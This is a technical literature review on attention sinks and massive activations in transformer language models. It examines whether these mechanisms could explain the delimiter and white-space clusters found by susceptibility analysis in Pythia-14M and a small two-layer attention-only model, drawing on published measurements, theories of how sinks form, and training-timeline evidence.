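The early studies covered few model families, and Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a start token in only three models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) examined 18 models with and without a start token. It used nearly the same definition of a massive activation, but strictly required the activation to be at least 1,000 times the median.

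In Gemma-7B and the two Gemma-2 models they tested, Owen and colleagues found massive activations only when the input contained a start token. The Gemma-3 models had them with or without a start token, but they were much smaller without one. Activations in Gemma-3 can exceed 65,536, which is too large for a common 16-bit number format. Owen and colleagues found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. We therefore can't tell from a model's size or release date whether it has massive activations, so we have to measure them.

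The same study also found massive activations at content words, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. This weakens the link between massive activations and uninformative tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines sinks as a small set of uninformative tokens that receive disproportionate attention. That definition fits most known cases, but the exceptions mean that token type alone doesn't reliably predict sinks.

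Owen and colleagues also trained a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, using a start token before every document. When they tested it with the start token, attention concentrated on that token in all layers. Without it, attention was less concentrated and was split between the first token and the full stop. This resembles the pattern in Mistral-7B, where a full stop acts as a sink when the usual start token is missing.

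### Sinks in small models

Gu and colleagues measured the sink metric in five model families and found sinks even in Pythia-14M, the model in which Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters. They plot the metric against model size, but don't give a number for Pythia-14M when they discuss the graph. They note that larger Pythia models tend to have more pronounced sinks, so the value for Pythia-14M is probably near the low end for its family.

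Gu and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, and found that 18% of its heads had a sink at the first token. In a model they trained with a billion parameters, the figure was 45%. It was above 90% for four published LLaMA and Mistral models, in the versions without chat training. These models differ in training as well as size, so their figures can't be extrapolated to Pythia-14M.

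Pythia-14M has 24 heads, so each head with a consistent sink adds about 4 percentage points to the metric, and a score of 10% would correspond to two or three heads. A sink in a few heads could affect the clusters more than a sink in all of them, because Gordon and colleagues remove each pair's average response and keep the differences between components. Testing this would require knowing which heads have a sink and whether those heads separate the clusters.

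This evidence has three gaps. First, Gu and colleagues studied sinks only at the first position and left full stops and newlines for future work, so their result for Pythia-14M is not evidence of a sink at any delimiter later in a text. Second, their metric measures attention, not activation size. They do show that the first token's hidden-state vector is unusually long in Pythia-1B, but that model is about 70 times larger than Pythia-14M. Third, sinks tend to be weaker in the early layers of the models they examined, and the 3-million-parameter model has only two layers and appears to have no published sink score.

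Gu and colleagues also measured the sink metric in four larger models on 100 texts from each of 17 parts of the Pile, including code, court opinions and emails. The metric hardly varied between the parts. But many of Gordon and colleagues' delimiter clusters are specific to one kind of text, such as the wrapped lines of court opinions or the address lists in the Enron emails. The number of heads with a first-token sink is therefore unlikely to explain these clusters.

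But this comparison is coarse, because a head's sink score is an average over a whole text. Two heads can have the same score and distribute their attention differently. For example, one head might always put 50% of its attention on the first token, while another puts 90% there for half of the predictions and 10% for the rest. Both have a score of about 0.5, but only the second could help distinguish one kind of target from another. If sinks contribute to the clusters, the evidence would be in this variation, which the score does not measure.

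### Repeated tokens

First-token sinks do not even require meaningful text. Gu and colleagues gave the models sequences of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and most of the sinks remained. They then drew a single token and repeated it throughout the sequence. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the first position:

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
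|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The zeros follow from how these models represent position. LLaMA and Mistral use rotary embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position but do not change the values. When every token is the same, every position starts with the same vector and so has the same value vector. A weighted average of identical values is that same value, whatever the attention weights, so each head adds the same update at every position. The MLP also turns identical inputs into identical outputs, so the hidden states are still identical after the first layer and, by the same argument, after every later layer.

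If the first token has a massive activation, so does every copy of it, and the attention spreads over all of them. In a model with no information about position, each of t visible tokens would receive exactly 1/t of the attention. With rotary embeddings the shares can differ, but Gu and colleagues prove that none of them can exceed

e^(2ξ) / (e^(2ξ) + t − 1)

where ξ is the largest size that an attention logit can reach. If ξ is 2, for instance, the limit is 46% for 64 tokens and 5% for 1,000. The proof thus rules out a strong first-token sink in long repeated sequences, while for short ones the measured zeros are better evidence.

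GPT-2 XL keeps its sink because it adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the first copy of a repeated token starts with a different vector from the second. When Gu and colleagues swapped the vectors for the first and fifth positions, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell from 62.3% to 1.4%, and the share at the fifth position was 57.6%. In this model, the sink moves with the first position's vector, whatever the token is.

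Repetition can also produce new sinks in the middle of a text. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied why language models often fail when a user asks them to repeat one word many times. They gave LLaMA2-7B ordinary text followed by a long run of one token. Over the run, the norms of the repeated tokens' hidden states grew to about that of the first token, and the repeated tokens received a similar amount of attention. This fits with the zeros that Gu and colleagues measured, because the first token receives less attention when many other tokens are also sinks.

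Yona and colleagues trace the effect to the first attention layer. The first token of a text can attend only to itself, so its update comes entirely from its own value. A token at the end of a long run attends mostly to copies of itself, so its update is almost the same as if it came first. If a head attends equally to every visible token and five other tokens precede the run, those five receive half of the attention when the run is five copies long, but only 1% when it is 495 copies long. Yona and colleagues prove that, as the run grows, the representation of its last token approaches that of the same token on its own. In the models they studied, certain neurons in an MLP block then respond to the repeated token as they would to a first token and add very large values to its hidden state.

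This is the only observed way that a run of white space might become a series of sinks, so it is relevant to the spacing fin. In the 3-million-parameter model, a run of spaces is a run of identical tokens. Yona and colleagues found that the size of the hidden state grows with the number of repetitions, and such a quantity could in principle help a model count spaces.

There are good reasons to doubt that this explains the fin. The 3-million-parameter model is attention-only, so it has no MLP neurons to produce the large values. The experiments also used much longer runs than typical indentation, with 500 copies in one test and 1,200 in another. If a head spread its attention evenly over 100 earlier tokens and eight spaces, the spaces would receive only 7% of it, and the last space would look nothing like a first token. The effect also can't easily explain the indentation clusters in Pythia-14M,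 because Pythia's tokenizer turns a run of up to 24 spaces into one token.

### Secondary sinks

Until 2025, most known sinks were at the first token or behaved like the sink there, appearing in the same early layer and lasting through most of the network. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that sinks, once formed, also persist in newer models, usually in Qwen2.5 and for most prompts in Qwen3. But *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind, which appears in the middle layers, can occur anywhere in a text and draws less attention.

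Researchers ran long solutions to mathematics problems through models from 11 families. In DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one solution looked ordinary up to layer 22. An MLP block there turned their hidden states to point in almost the same direction as the first token's and greatly increased their norm. These tokens then drew heavy attention. Some of these secondary sinks lasted for 2 layers and others for 22. They appeared at about the depth where the first token's sink was weakest, which may mean that they partly replace it.

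Secondary sinks usually occur at uninformative tokens, but most uninformative tokens do not become sinks. Wong and colleagues compared the hidden states of future sinks with those of other uninformative tokens. They could not clearly separate the two in the early layers, but by layer 19, three layers before the sinks appeared, the hidden states formed two distinct clusters. The model had therefore processed similar tokens differently according to their context. Context also separates the clusters in Pythia-14M, such as those for opening brackets.

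This makes secondary sinks a better candidate than the first-token sink for explaining the delimiter groups. The main problem is that Pythia-14M may be too small to have them. Wong and colleagues found secondary sinks in several Qwen families and in DeepSeek-14B, but not in CodeLlama and several other models, and the sinks were absent or very weak in small base models. In Qwen2 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, they became prominent only after further training on mathematics. Pythia-14M had no such training, and even the smaller of these Qwen2 models has over 100 times as many parameters. Secondary sinks in Pythia-14M would therefore be an exception to what is now known about them.

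### Shared locations and causes

Even if Pythia-14M had a sink at the first full stop of a text, as LLaMA2-7B does, the sink's location alone would not explain C189, the cluster of newlines after sentences. In a text with 40 sentences, only one of the full stops would be the sink. For a newline after any later sentence, the full stop just before it would be an ordinary token, and the sink would be further back in the context. The heads might still use that sink differently before newlines, but we can't tell from a list of sink locations whether they do.

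In models of the third class, more delimiters can hold massive activations, so a target in a delimiter group is more likely to have a sink nearby. But finding sinks near delimiter groups would not show that one causes the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that massive activations occur at delimiters because these tokens carry little meaning for a large value to overwrite. Gordon and colleagues attribute their clusters to regularities in the text, and delimiters follow strict rules of grammar and layout. If both are right, sinks and delimiter groups would occur at the same kinds of token for separate reasons.

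## Theories of why sinks form, and what a small model needs for one

Published measurements don't show whether the 3-million-parameter model and Pythia-14M have sinks at delimiters. Theories of why sinks form can partly fill this gap, because they specify what a model needs to form one. Some also come with experiments on networks of one to three layers, which are closer in size to the models in the susceptibility studies than LLaMA or Mistral are.

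### A head that copies or does nothing

The most detailed theory starts from an artificial task. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Bigram-Backcopy, in which each sequence begins with a start token and continues with characters from a vocabulary of 64. Normally the next character depends only on the current one, with probabilities estimated from Shakespeare. The three most common characters, `t`, `e` and the space, are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it. So `h t` continues with `h`, and `h t h` continues with whatever tends to follow `h`.

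The simplest model had one attention head and one MLP (feed-forward block). The MLP can learn what tends to follow the current character, but only the head can fetch the character before a trigger. Guo and colleagues tested this by setting the output of each part to zero. Without the MLP, the ordinary predictions fell almost to chance, but copying remained clearly better than guessing. Zeroing the head's output made copying worse than guessing and left the ordinary predictions unaffected.

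When the last character is a trigger, the trained head attends to the character before it. After most other characters, it puts most of its attention on the start token, which has the smallest value vector in the sequence, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Guo and colleagues call a head dormant on inputs where it attends mostly to a sink, such as the start token, and adds almost nothing to the output. They call this head active when the last character is a trigger.

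The space character is one of the triggers, so white space can also activate a head. Like any attention pattern, dormancy could help separate two kinds of context, but it can't by itself separate two targets that follow the same context.

Large language models have similar heads. In LLaMA2-7B, head 25 of layer 16 is dormant on Wikipedia articles and active on code from GitHub. When Guo and colleagues set its output to zero, predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. Head 28 in the same layer tends to be active on Wikipedia and dormant on code. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that becomes active when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the largest value vector and the start token has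 the smallest. This head uses the punctuation mark as a source of information, not as a sink.

These examples suggest how sinks could produce groups in susceptibility space. If a head stays dormant under small changes to its weights, those changes have little effect on the loss for the target. The head's susceptibility should then be about the same for all pairs on which it is dormant, so contexts that leave the same heads dormant would have similar values for those heads in their susceptibility vectors. Guo and colleagues did not measure susceptibilities, so this is only an inference from the mechanism they describe.

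### Feedback between attention and values

A dormant head could in principle spread its attention evenly, and the theory has to explain why it uses a sink instead. The reason is that ordinary characters need large value vectors, or the head could not copy them after a trigger. When there is nothing to copy, any attention on these characters adds noise to the prediction. Guo and colleagues describe this with a simplified model, whose output scores after a non-trigger character v are

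log p(v) + (e^α · β + Σₖ Mₖ ξₖ eₖ) / (e^α + M)

Here the MLP supplies the correct prediction, log p(v). The start token has attention logit α and value vector β, and all other attention logits are zero. The context contains M other characters, of which Mₖ are copies of character k. Each copy has a value of size ξₖ that raises the score of k, and eₖ is the unit vector for that score.

Suppose β is zero and the context has 100 other characters. If α is also zero, the start token receives 1% of the attention and the other characters 99%. If α rises to 6.8, e^α is about 900 and the start token receives 90%, so the noise from the other characters falls to about a tenth of its former size.

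Two effects then reinforce each other. As long as the start token has a small value, more attention on it means less noise, so training raises α. Guo and colleagues prove that α grows roughly as half the logarithm of training time, so each further unit of α takes about 7.4 times as much training as the one before, and growth slows but never stops. The more attention the start token receives, the more its value vector affects the predictions, so training removes the parts of that vector that make the predictions worse. What remains adds nearly the same number to every character's score, which doesn't change the softmax's output. With 64 characters, a random initial value vector shrinks to about an eighth of its length.

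The trained one-layer model behaved much like this. Its errors were close to their minimum after 1,000 steps, but attention on the start token kept growing and that token's value kept shrinking. A strong sink therefore doesn't mean that the model's predictions still depend on the sink growing further.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the proof. Solutions with a small α also minimize the loss in the simplified model, because the start token's value can cancel the noise from the other characters. But the proof assumes that character counts are the same in every context. In real text they vary, so a fixed value vector can't always cancel the noise, which is a reason to expect a sink to form instead.

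Guo and colleagues expect the mechanism to operate in any model that can make some predictions well without a certain head, but in which the values of ordinary tokens must stay large because the head uses them at other times. Neither condition requires many layers.

### Delimiters as sinks

In some inputs to the one-layer model, trigger characters also serve as sinks. Guo and colleagues state that solving Bigram-Backcopy requires several sink tokens, but they do not explain why. This is hard to reconcile with one of their theorems, for which they construct a model whose only sink is the start token and which solves the task in the limit of very large logits.

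The rules of the task explain why triggers can serve as additional sinks. The character after a trigger is a copy of the one before it, so two triggers never occur in a row except at the beginning of a sequence. The head therefore never has to copy a trigger, and a trigger's value vector can shrink to zero without harming any prediction. When Guo and colleagues trained the model without a start token, the first character did not become a sink, and triggers and delimiters appeared to act as sinks instead.

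The same reasoning suggests that a delimiter in a language model can become a sink if heads rarely need its value. A full stop in prose might qualify, but an opening bracket in code is less likely to, because it indicates that a closing one must follow. Guo and colleagues use this contrast to explain why, on prose, LLaMA2-7B and OLMo-7B have sinks at both the first token and the first delimiter, whereas LLaMA 3.1-8B has one only at the start token. They conjecture that delimiters are too informative to serve as sinks in models trained on more code.

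| Model | Code in the training data | Sinks on prose |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | At most 0.16 trillion tokens (8%) | First token and first delimiter |
| OLMo | About 0.41 trillion tokens (14%) | First token and first delimiter |
| LLaMA 3.1 | About 2.6 trillion tokens (17%) | Start token only |

The evidence for this is weak. OLMo behaves like LLaMA2, but its percentage, calculated assuming the full three trillion tokens of its training corpus, is closer to LLaMA 3.1's. The three models also differ in many other ways, and Guo and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models on different amounts of code.

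If the conjecture is right, it counts against the sink explanation for some clusters in Pythia-14M. One such cluster (C162) consists of newlines after a closing brace in code, where the brace helps the model predict what comes next. A head that uses this information needs the brace's value vector, so the brace would be a poor sink for that head.

### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks help the network as a whole by keeping attention away from the other tokens, which prevents what they call over-mixing. If every layer averages many tokens together, their hidden states become more and more alike, and in the extreme case the model can no longer tell them apart.

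They support the argument with a bound on how strongly a small change to token i can affect token j after L layers:

effect ≤ C^L · Σ (product of the weights along each path from i to j)

A path takes one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same token or moves to a later one. The weight of a step is the sum of all the heads' attention weights for it, plus a small constant if the step stays in place. C is a constant that depends on the network. If a sink receives 90% of every head's attention, a move between two ordinary tokens has about a tenth of the weight it would have without the sink, and a path with two such moves has about a hundredth.

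Depth and length matter because both increase the number of paths. Between two tokens 10 positions apart, there are 11 paths in a two-layer model and 3,003 in a six-layer one. At a distance of 100 positions, the figures are 101 and nearly 97 million. Most of these paths have very little weight, so the counts exaggerate the difference, but a two-layer model still has far fewer opportunities for over-mixing. The bound is only an upper limit, and it leaves out how changing a token affects the attention weights.

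Barbero and colleagues tested the prediction about length by training models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training sequences. The models trained on 128-token sequences had essentially no sinks. Sinks were much more common in models trained on longer sequences, although all the models reached similar losses. To study size, Barbero and colleagues compared published LLaMA 3.1 models, using a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.3. They found first-token sinks in 46% of heads in the model with 32 layers, 73% with 80 layers and 78% with 126 layers. The deeper models also have more heads and more parameters, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

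They also replaced a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" with "best". The change spread much further through the hidden states when they left out the start token. This agrees with the theory, but models always trained with a start token in first place can fail badly without it, so some of the spread may come from the unfamiliar input.

Over-mixing is probably not the only reason sinks form, since Guo and colleagues produced one in a single-layer network, where repeated averaging cannot occur. The argument also concerns the first token, which all later tokens can attend to. It does not specifically explain why a sink would form at a full stop or a newline in the middle of a text.

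*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) extends the idea to massive activations. On this account, sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations limit mixing between ordinary tokens and the sink. The second kind of mixing matters because every token that attends to a sink takes in some of the sink's value, which could also make the tokens more alike. In one experiment, the researchers suppressed massive activations entirely and could still recover the sinks by removing the sink token's value vector. This suggests that a dormant head needs a token that adds nothing when the head attends to it, and that a massive activation is only one way to provide this.

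### Where massive activations come from

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer in each model they examined. In their main example, Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is about as large as the other tokens' until layer 7. It then becomes hundreds of times larger in two steps.

The first step is RMSNorm, which rescales the hidden state before it enters the feed-forward block. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

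RMSNorm(x)ᵢ = wᵢ · xᵢ / √(mean of the squared entries of x)

Suppose RMSNorm's weights are 10, 1, 1 and 1. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) both have length 2 and a root mean square of 1. After RMSNorm, their lengths are 20 and 2. In layer 7 of Qwen3-4B, the first token's hidden state is concentrated in dimensions with large weights, so RMSNorm enlarges it much more than the other tokens' hidden states.

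In the second step, the feed-forward block amplifies the result and adds it to the residual stream. Shi and colleagues conclude that this block is the main source of the massive activation, while RMSNorm controls its scale. Attention sinks appear in the next layer. Later layers carry the large values forward because they only add their own updates to the stream.

Qwen3-4B has no dedicated start token, so the first token may be any word. Even so, from layer 7 onwards, the first token's hidden state has nearly the same direction and length for different texts. The heads therefore receive almost the same key at the first position in every text, which explains how an arbitrary word can become a reliable sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* likewise describes massive activations as implicit parameters of the model, because they stay nearly constant across layers. It reports that sinks act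 more locally, biasing individual heads towards short-range dependencies.

In LLaMA 3.1-8B, the layer with the jump may depend on an earlier one. Guo and colleagues ran a short test phrase through the model and set the MLP output to zero in one layer at a time. The start token's unusually large hidden state disappeared only when they zeroed the MLP in the first or second layer. But many heads in the first layer already had a sink at the start token, before any MLP had acted. In the head with the clearest sink, nearly all the queries were almost perpendicular to every key except the start token's, and the start token's value was close to zero. Keys and values learned for a single token can therefore produce a sink without a massive activation. Among the other tokens in the phrase, the delimiters had the keys most similar to the start token's.

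Depth seems to matter more for massive activations than for sinks. On Bigram-Backcopy, hidden states at the start token grew unusually large in models with three or more layers, but not in models with one or two. The smallest network with a clear effect had two layers, each with attention and an MLP, followed by an extra MLP. Guo and colleagues suggest that the growth depends on Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each update. The gradients that enlarge the start token's hidden state soon become tiny but keep the same direction, and Adam turns them into steps of constant size. These experiments measured the length of the whole hidden-state vector, so they are only indirect evidence about individual massive values.

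### What the two susceptibility models permit

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, give the architecture of the 3-million-parameter model. It differs from Pythia-14M in the feature that matters most for massive activations:

| | 3-million-parameter model | Pythia-14M |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 6 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
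| Feed-forward blocks | None | One per layer |
| Known route to massive activations | Closed | Open |
| First-token sink | Possible, but apparently no published measurement | Found by Gu and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues call the smaller model attention-only but list MLP (feed-forward) weights among its parameters. This is probably a slip, because the parameter counts leave no room for an MLP. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version, and the second layer adds 263,680 parameters. The query, key, value and output matrices account for 262,144 of these, and the remaining 1,536 are far too few for an MLP.

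This model has no feed-forward blocks, so it cannot form massive activations in the way Shi and colleagues describe. It does normalize the hidden state before each attention layer, and Hoogland and colleagues trained it with a variant of Adam, but neither is enough without a block that amplifies the result. A massive activation is still possible in principle. A normalized hidden state with 256 entries has a length of about 16, ignoring the learned scale, so a head would have to stretch it more than sixfold to write a single value above 100. The start token's embedding could also contain a large number. But without a measurement, there is little reason to expect massive activations here or to use them to explain the spacing fin.

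An attention sink is much easier for this model to form. Its learned position vectors enter the queries and keys but not the values, an arrangement that researchers call a Shortformer embedding. Leaving out normalization, the attention logits and values are

sᵢⱼ = W_Q(xᵢ + pᵢ) · W_K(xⱼ + pⱼ) / √d  and  vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

where x is the hidden state, p is the position vector and the W's are learned matrices. Part of the logit depends only on the two positions. A head can therefore learn to attend to the first position whatever the text contains, and Hoogland and colleagues note that this kind of constant attention is straightforward with such an embedding.

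The values are more of a constraint, because in the first layer a token has the same value wherever it occurs. If the first token were an ordinary word, a head that attended to it would add that word's usual value to the residual stream, so it could not use that position to do nothing. A start token avoids this problem because it is always the same and no head has to copy it. The case for a first-layer sink therefore depends on the model having a start token, and Hoogland and colleagues do not mention one in their account of the tokenizer and training settings.

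The model also seems to meet the two conditions for dormant heads. Information can pass directly from a token's embedding to the output, so the model can learn what tends to follow a token without using its heads. Hoogland and colleagues found that it learned such two-token statistics within the first 900 of its 50,000 training steps. The last two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which have nothing to copy if the current token has not occurred before, much like the head in Bigram-Backcopy when there is no trigger. They are the most obvious candidates for dormancy, but they belong to the circuit that separates induction patterns from word endings, so a sink in these heads would not by itself explain why closing brackets or spaces form a group.

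The over-mixing theory gives a weaker prediction. The model was trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, eight times the length at which Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks, and its training total of about 5 billion tokens was similar to theirs. But the model has only two layers, so there is little repeated mixing to limit.

Pythia-14M has six layers with feed-forward blocks, more than the minimum that produced large hidden states on Bigram-Backcopy, so attention sinks and massive activations both remain possible explanations for its 510 clusters. But white-space groups occur in both models, and only Pythia-14M has the components known to produce massive activations. If the two sets of groups have a common cause, attention sinks are more plausible than massive activations.

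## When sinks and delimiter groups appear in training

If attention sinks cause a delimiter group, they cannot form after it. Researchers can date both from checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that are often saved at intervals during training. Several studies have followed sinks or massive activations through training, and Wang and colleagues have followed the delimiter groups. No published study appears to have recorded both in the same run, so the available dates come from different models.

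### Attention sinks

Gu and colleagues give the clearest timing for when sinks appear. They trained a 60-million-parameter model on text from the Pile for 20,000 steps of 1 million tokens each. First-token sinks emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000, after 1 to 2 billion tokens, and then became more pronounced.

Whether and when sinks appear depends on the training settings and the amount of text. A lower learning rate, which makes each weight update smaller, slowed the fall in loss and delayed the sinks. Gu and colleagues repeated the training with smaller and smaller amounts of distinct text, from 5 billion tokens down to 50 million, but kept the number of steps and the batch size the same. With less text, the sinks disappeared.

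Gu and colleagues looked only at the first token. The best record for a delimiter comes from OLMo-7B, which Guo and colleagues followed for 449,000 training steps. They ran the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through each checkpoint and measured attention in layer 24. The combined share of attention on the first token and the full stop rose quickly early in training, then stayed between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the value vectors of these tokens shrank and the first token's attention logits continued to grow, although attention had little room left to increase.

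This record comes from one short text. Its attention curve adds together the attention on the first token and the full stop, so it doesn't show whether the two became sinks at the same time or the full stop became one later.

Depth may also affect the timing. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) follows a model with the Pythia-410M architecture and reports that attention to the first token rises sharply in the middle and late layers. The 3-million-parameter model has only two layers, so it may follow a different schedule.

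### Massive activations

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, studied nine Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. At 37 or more checkpoints per model, they ran 10 texts through the model and divided the largest activation in each layer by the median. No model had massive activations before training. By the end of training, the highest ratio was 3,200 in Pythia-12B and 2,350 in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-14M it was only 83, and the largest activations were also well below 100.

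Pythia-14M therefore has no massive activations on these texts by Sun and colleagues' definition, yet it has 510 clusters. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues relax the definition for small models because the largest activations there also stay in the same dimensions and persist across texts. So the clusters could still depend on unusually large activations, but the strict version of the massive-activation hypothesis has little support in this model.

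In the early and late layers, the ratio peaked within the first 60,000 of 143,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers it was still rising when training ended. The difference between the layers was clearest in models with at least 410 million parameters. One formula fits both patterns:

r(t) = A · e^(−κx) · log x + K, where x = γt + t₀

Here t is the training step. The logarithm makes the ratio rise quickly and then more slowly, and the exponential eventually brings it back towards K. The ratio peaks where κ · x · log x = 1, which is at x ≈ 5.7 for κ = 0.1. Halving γ doubles the number of steps needed to reach the peak.

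Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues then tried to predict these parameters from each model's architecture. For K, the predictions explained 85% of the variance in layers held out from the fit. For γ, which has the strongest influence on when the peak comes, the best method explained about 6%. Architecture is therefore almost no help in predicting γ, even within one model family, which is a strong reason not to assume that the timing found in one model applies to another.

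*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, by some of the same researchers, adds experiments on three new models:

| Parameters | Training steps | Tokens per step | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 40,000 | 49,000 | 2.0 billion |
| 203 million | 20,000 | 33,000 | 0.7 billion |
| 380 million | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.2 billion |

The researchers treat the largest activation at the sink token as the massive activation, even if it is below the usual thresholds. The dimension that holds it varies with the random seed. In the 51-million-parameter model, it was dimension 207 with seed 1337 and dimension 263 with seed 2024. With seed 1337, the largest value moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. In Pythia-410M, the three dimensions with the largest activations settled by about step 4,000 and kept their places through step 143,000. In two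 more Pythia-410M runs with different seeds, the largest activations settled in entirely different dimensions.

Weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step, limits activation growth in the experiments, although the study's subtitle mentions "weight-decay-driven growth". The researchers continued training the 51-million-parameter model for 8,000 steps from a checkpoint near the peak. Without weight decay, the median activation kept rising. With it, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate, while the largest activation levelled off.

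They also varied the strength of the weight decay, λ, between 0.05 and 0.4. Stronger decay brought the peak forward and made it lower, with a height roughly proportional to 1/√λ, so four times as much decay halved the peak. The researchers explain this as a balance. The optimizer makes the weights behind a large activation grow, but their relative growth rate falls with the activation's size m, roughly as c/m². Growth stops when this rate equals λ:

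c/m² = λ, so m = √(c/λ)

The exponent comes from the measured peaks, so the formula summarizes the result rather than confirming the explanation independently.

At the standard setting, the largest activation peaked near step 20,000, but in one layer its ratio to the median kept rising, to about 400, because the median fell faster. The rising ratios in Pythia's middle layers therefore don't show that the activations themselves kept growing.

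In the last stage, consolidation, the sink token's activations become concentrated in a few dimensions. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 in Pythia-410M, the three leading dimensions increased their share of the token's squared length from 55% to 99%, while activations in many other dimensions faded. At step 16,000, setting all three to zero reduced average attention to the first token by 0.08, whereas setting any one of them to zero reduced it by at most 0.015. The sink was already spread over several dimensions at that point, so it does not form at the step when one activation first stands out.

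### Delimiter groups

Wang and colleagues mapped the 3-million-parameter model at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. Training used about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps, or about 100,000 tokens per step, which is roughly 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

At step 900, the map shows little separation by pattern. The first principal component explains 98.81% of the variance, which leaves 1.2% for all other differences between targets. By the end of training, that share has grown to 4.8%.

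The average susceptibility of white-space targets starts to fall in both layers at around step 1,000. At step 9,000, some of these targets form a group apart from the main body of the map. Wang and colleagues checked that this group stays separate when UMAP uses 125 neighbours instead of 45. Word starts and word ends have also moved in opposite directions by step 9,000, but the rest of the map still looks mixed.

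At step 17,500, the patterns form visible bands, and the detached group has joined the body at one end, next to spaces that follow ordinary text. By step 49,900 it has also joined a region of newlines, which gives the spacing fin its final form. Brackets have no separate date in this account, but their region becomes visible with the other bands, at some point between steps 9,000 and 17,500.

All four copies of the model end up with a fin, but only the first two show a group of white-space targets breaking away from the body. Nothing similar is visible in the other two at the same checkpoints, so detachment can't be a necessary step towards the fin.

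The early maps may also be unreliable, because the sampling method assumes weights near a local minimum of the loss, and a model early in training may be far from one. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training with a related measure, as long as they kept the sampled weights close to the checkpoint. This makes the early maps more credible, but sampling could still hide some structure at step 900.

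### Changes that coincide with the induction circuit

Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, begin to form between steps 9,000 and 17,500, after the previous-token heads that supply them with information. Much of what happens in this period coincides with their formation. The susceptibilities of induction targets rise slowly from about step 2,000, then quickly from shortly before step 10,000. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variance among these targets grows from 2.3% to 6.4%. Wang and colleagues attribute the thickening of the map, and the bands across it, to the induction circuit.

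So the bracket region becomes visible while the induction circuit is changing the whole map. The timing is not enough to determine whether the region comes from a sink, the induction circuit, or a bracket-matching mechanism that forms in the same period.

The white-space targets start to move before the induction circuit is finished, so the finished circuit can't be the reason. A better fit is the change Hoogland and colleagues found after about step 900, when the model's position vectors become useful for prediction. These vectors could let a head attend to the start of the text, as a sink explanation requires. But they also help with common multi-token sequences, which the model learns in the same stage, and could help it count spaces.

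Sinks and induction heads may form together. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random tokens that ended with a pair the model could predict by induction. At the random tokens, where there was nothing to copy, some heads put more than 90% of their attention on the first token. Guo and colleagues saw something similar on Bigram-Backcopy, where attention to the start token began to rise as the model learned to copy. If the 3-million-parameter model behaves the same way, some of its sinks would appear together with the induction heads.

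### Steps and tokens give different answers

The table converts steps to tokens where possible. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) gives Pythia's training total as 300 billion tokens, which is about 2.1 million tokens per step over 143,000 steps.

| Source | Model | Event | Step | Tokens seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 60 million parameters | First-token sinks emerge | 1,000–2,000 | 1–2 billion |
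| Guo and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Attention to first token and full stop rises | Early in training | – |
| Guo and colleagues | OLMo-7B | Value vectors of these tokens shrink | 10,000–100,000 | – |
| *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* | 51 million parameters | Leading dimension settles | About 5,000 | 0.25 billion |
| *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* | 51 million parameters | Largest activation peaks | About 20,000 | 1 billion |
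| *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* | Pythia-410M | Three leading dimensions settle | About 4,000 | 8 billion |
| Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues | Nine Pythia models | Ratio peaks in early and late layers | By 60,000 | By 126 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 million parameters | Little separation by pattern | 900 | 0.09 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 million parameters | White-space targets begin to move | About 1,000 | 0.1 billion |
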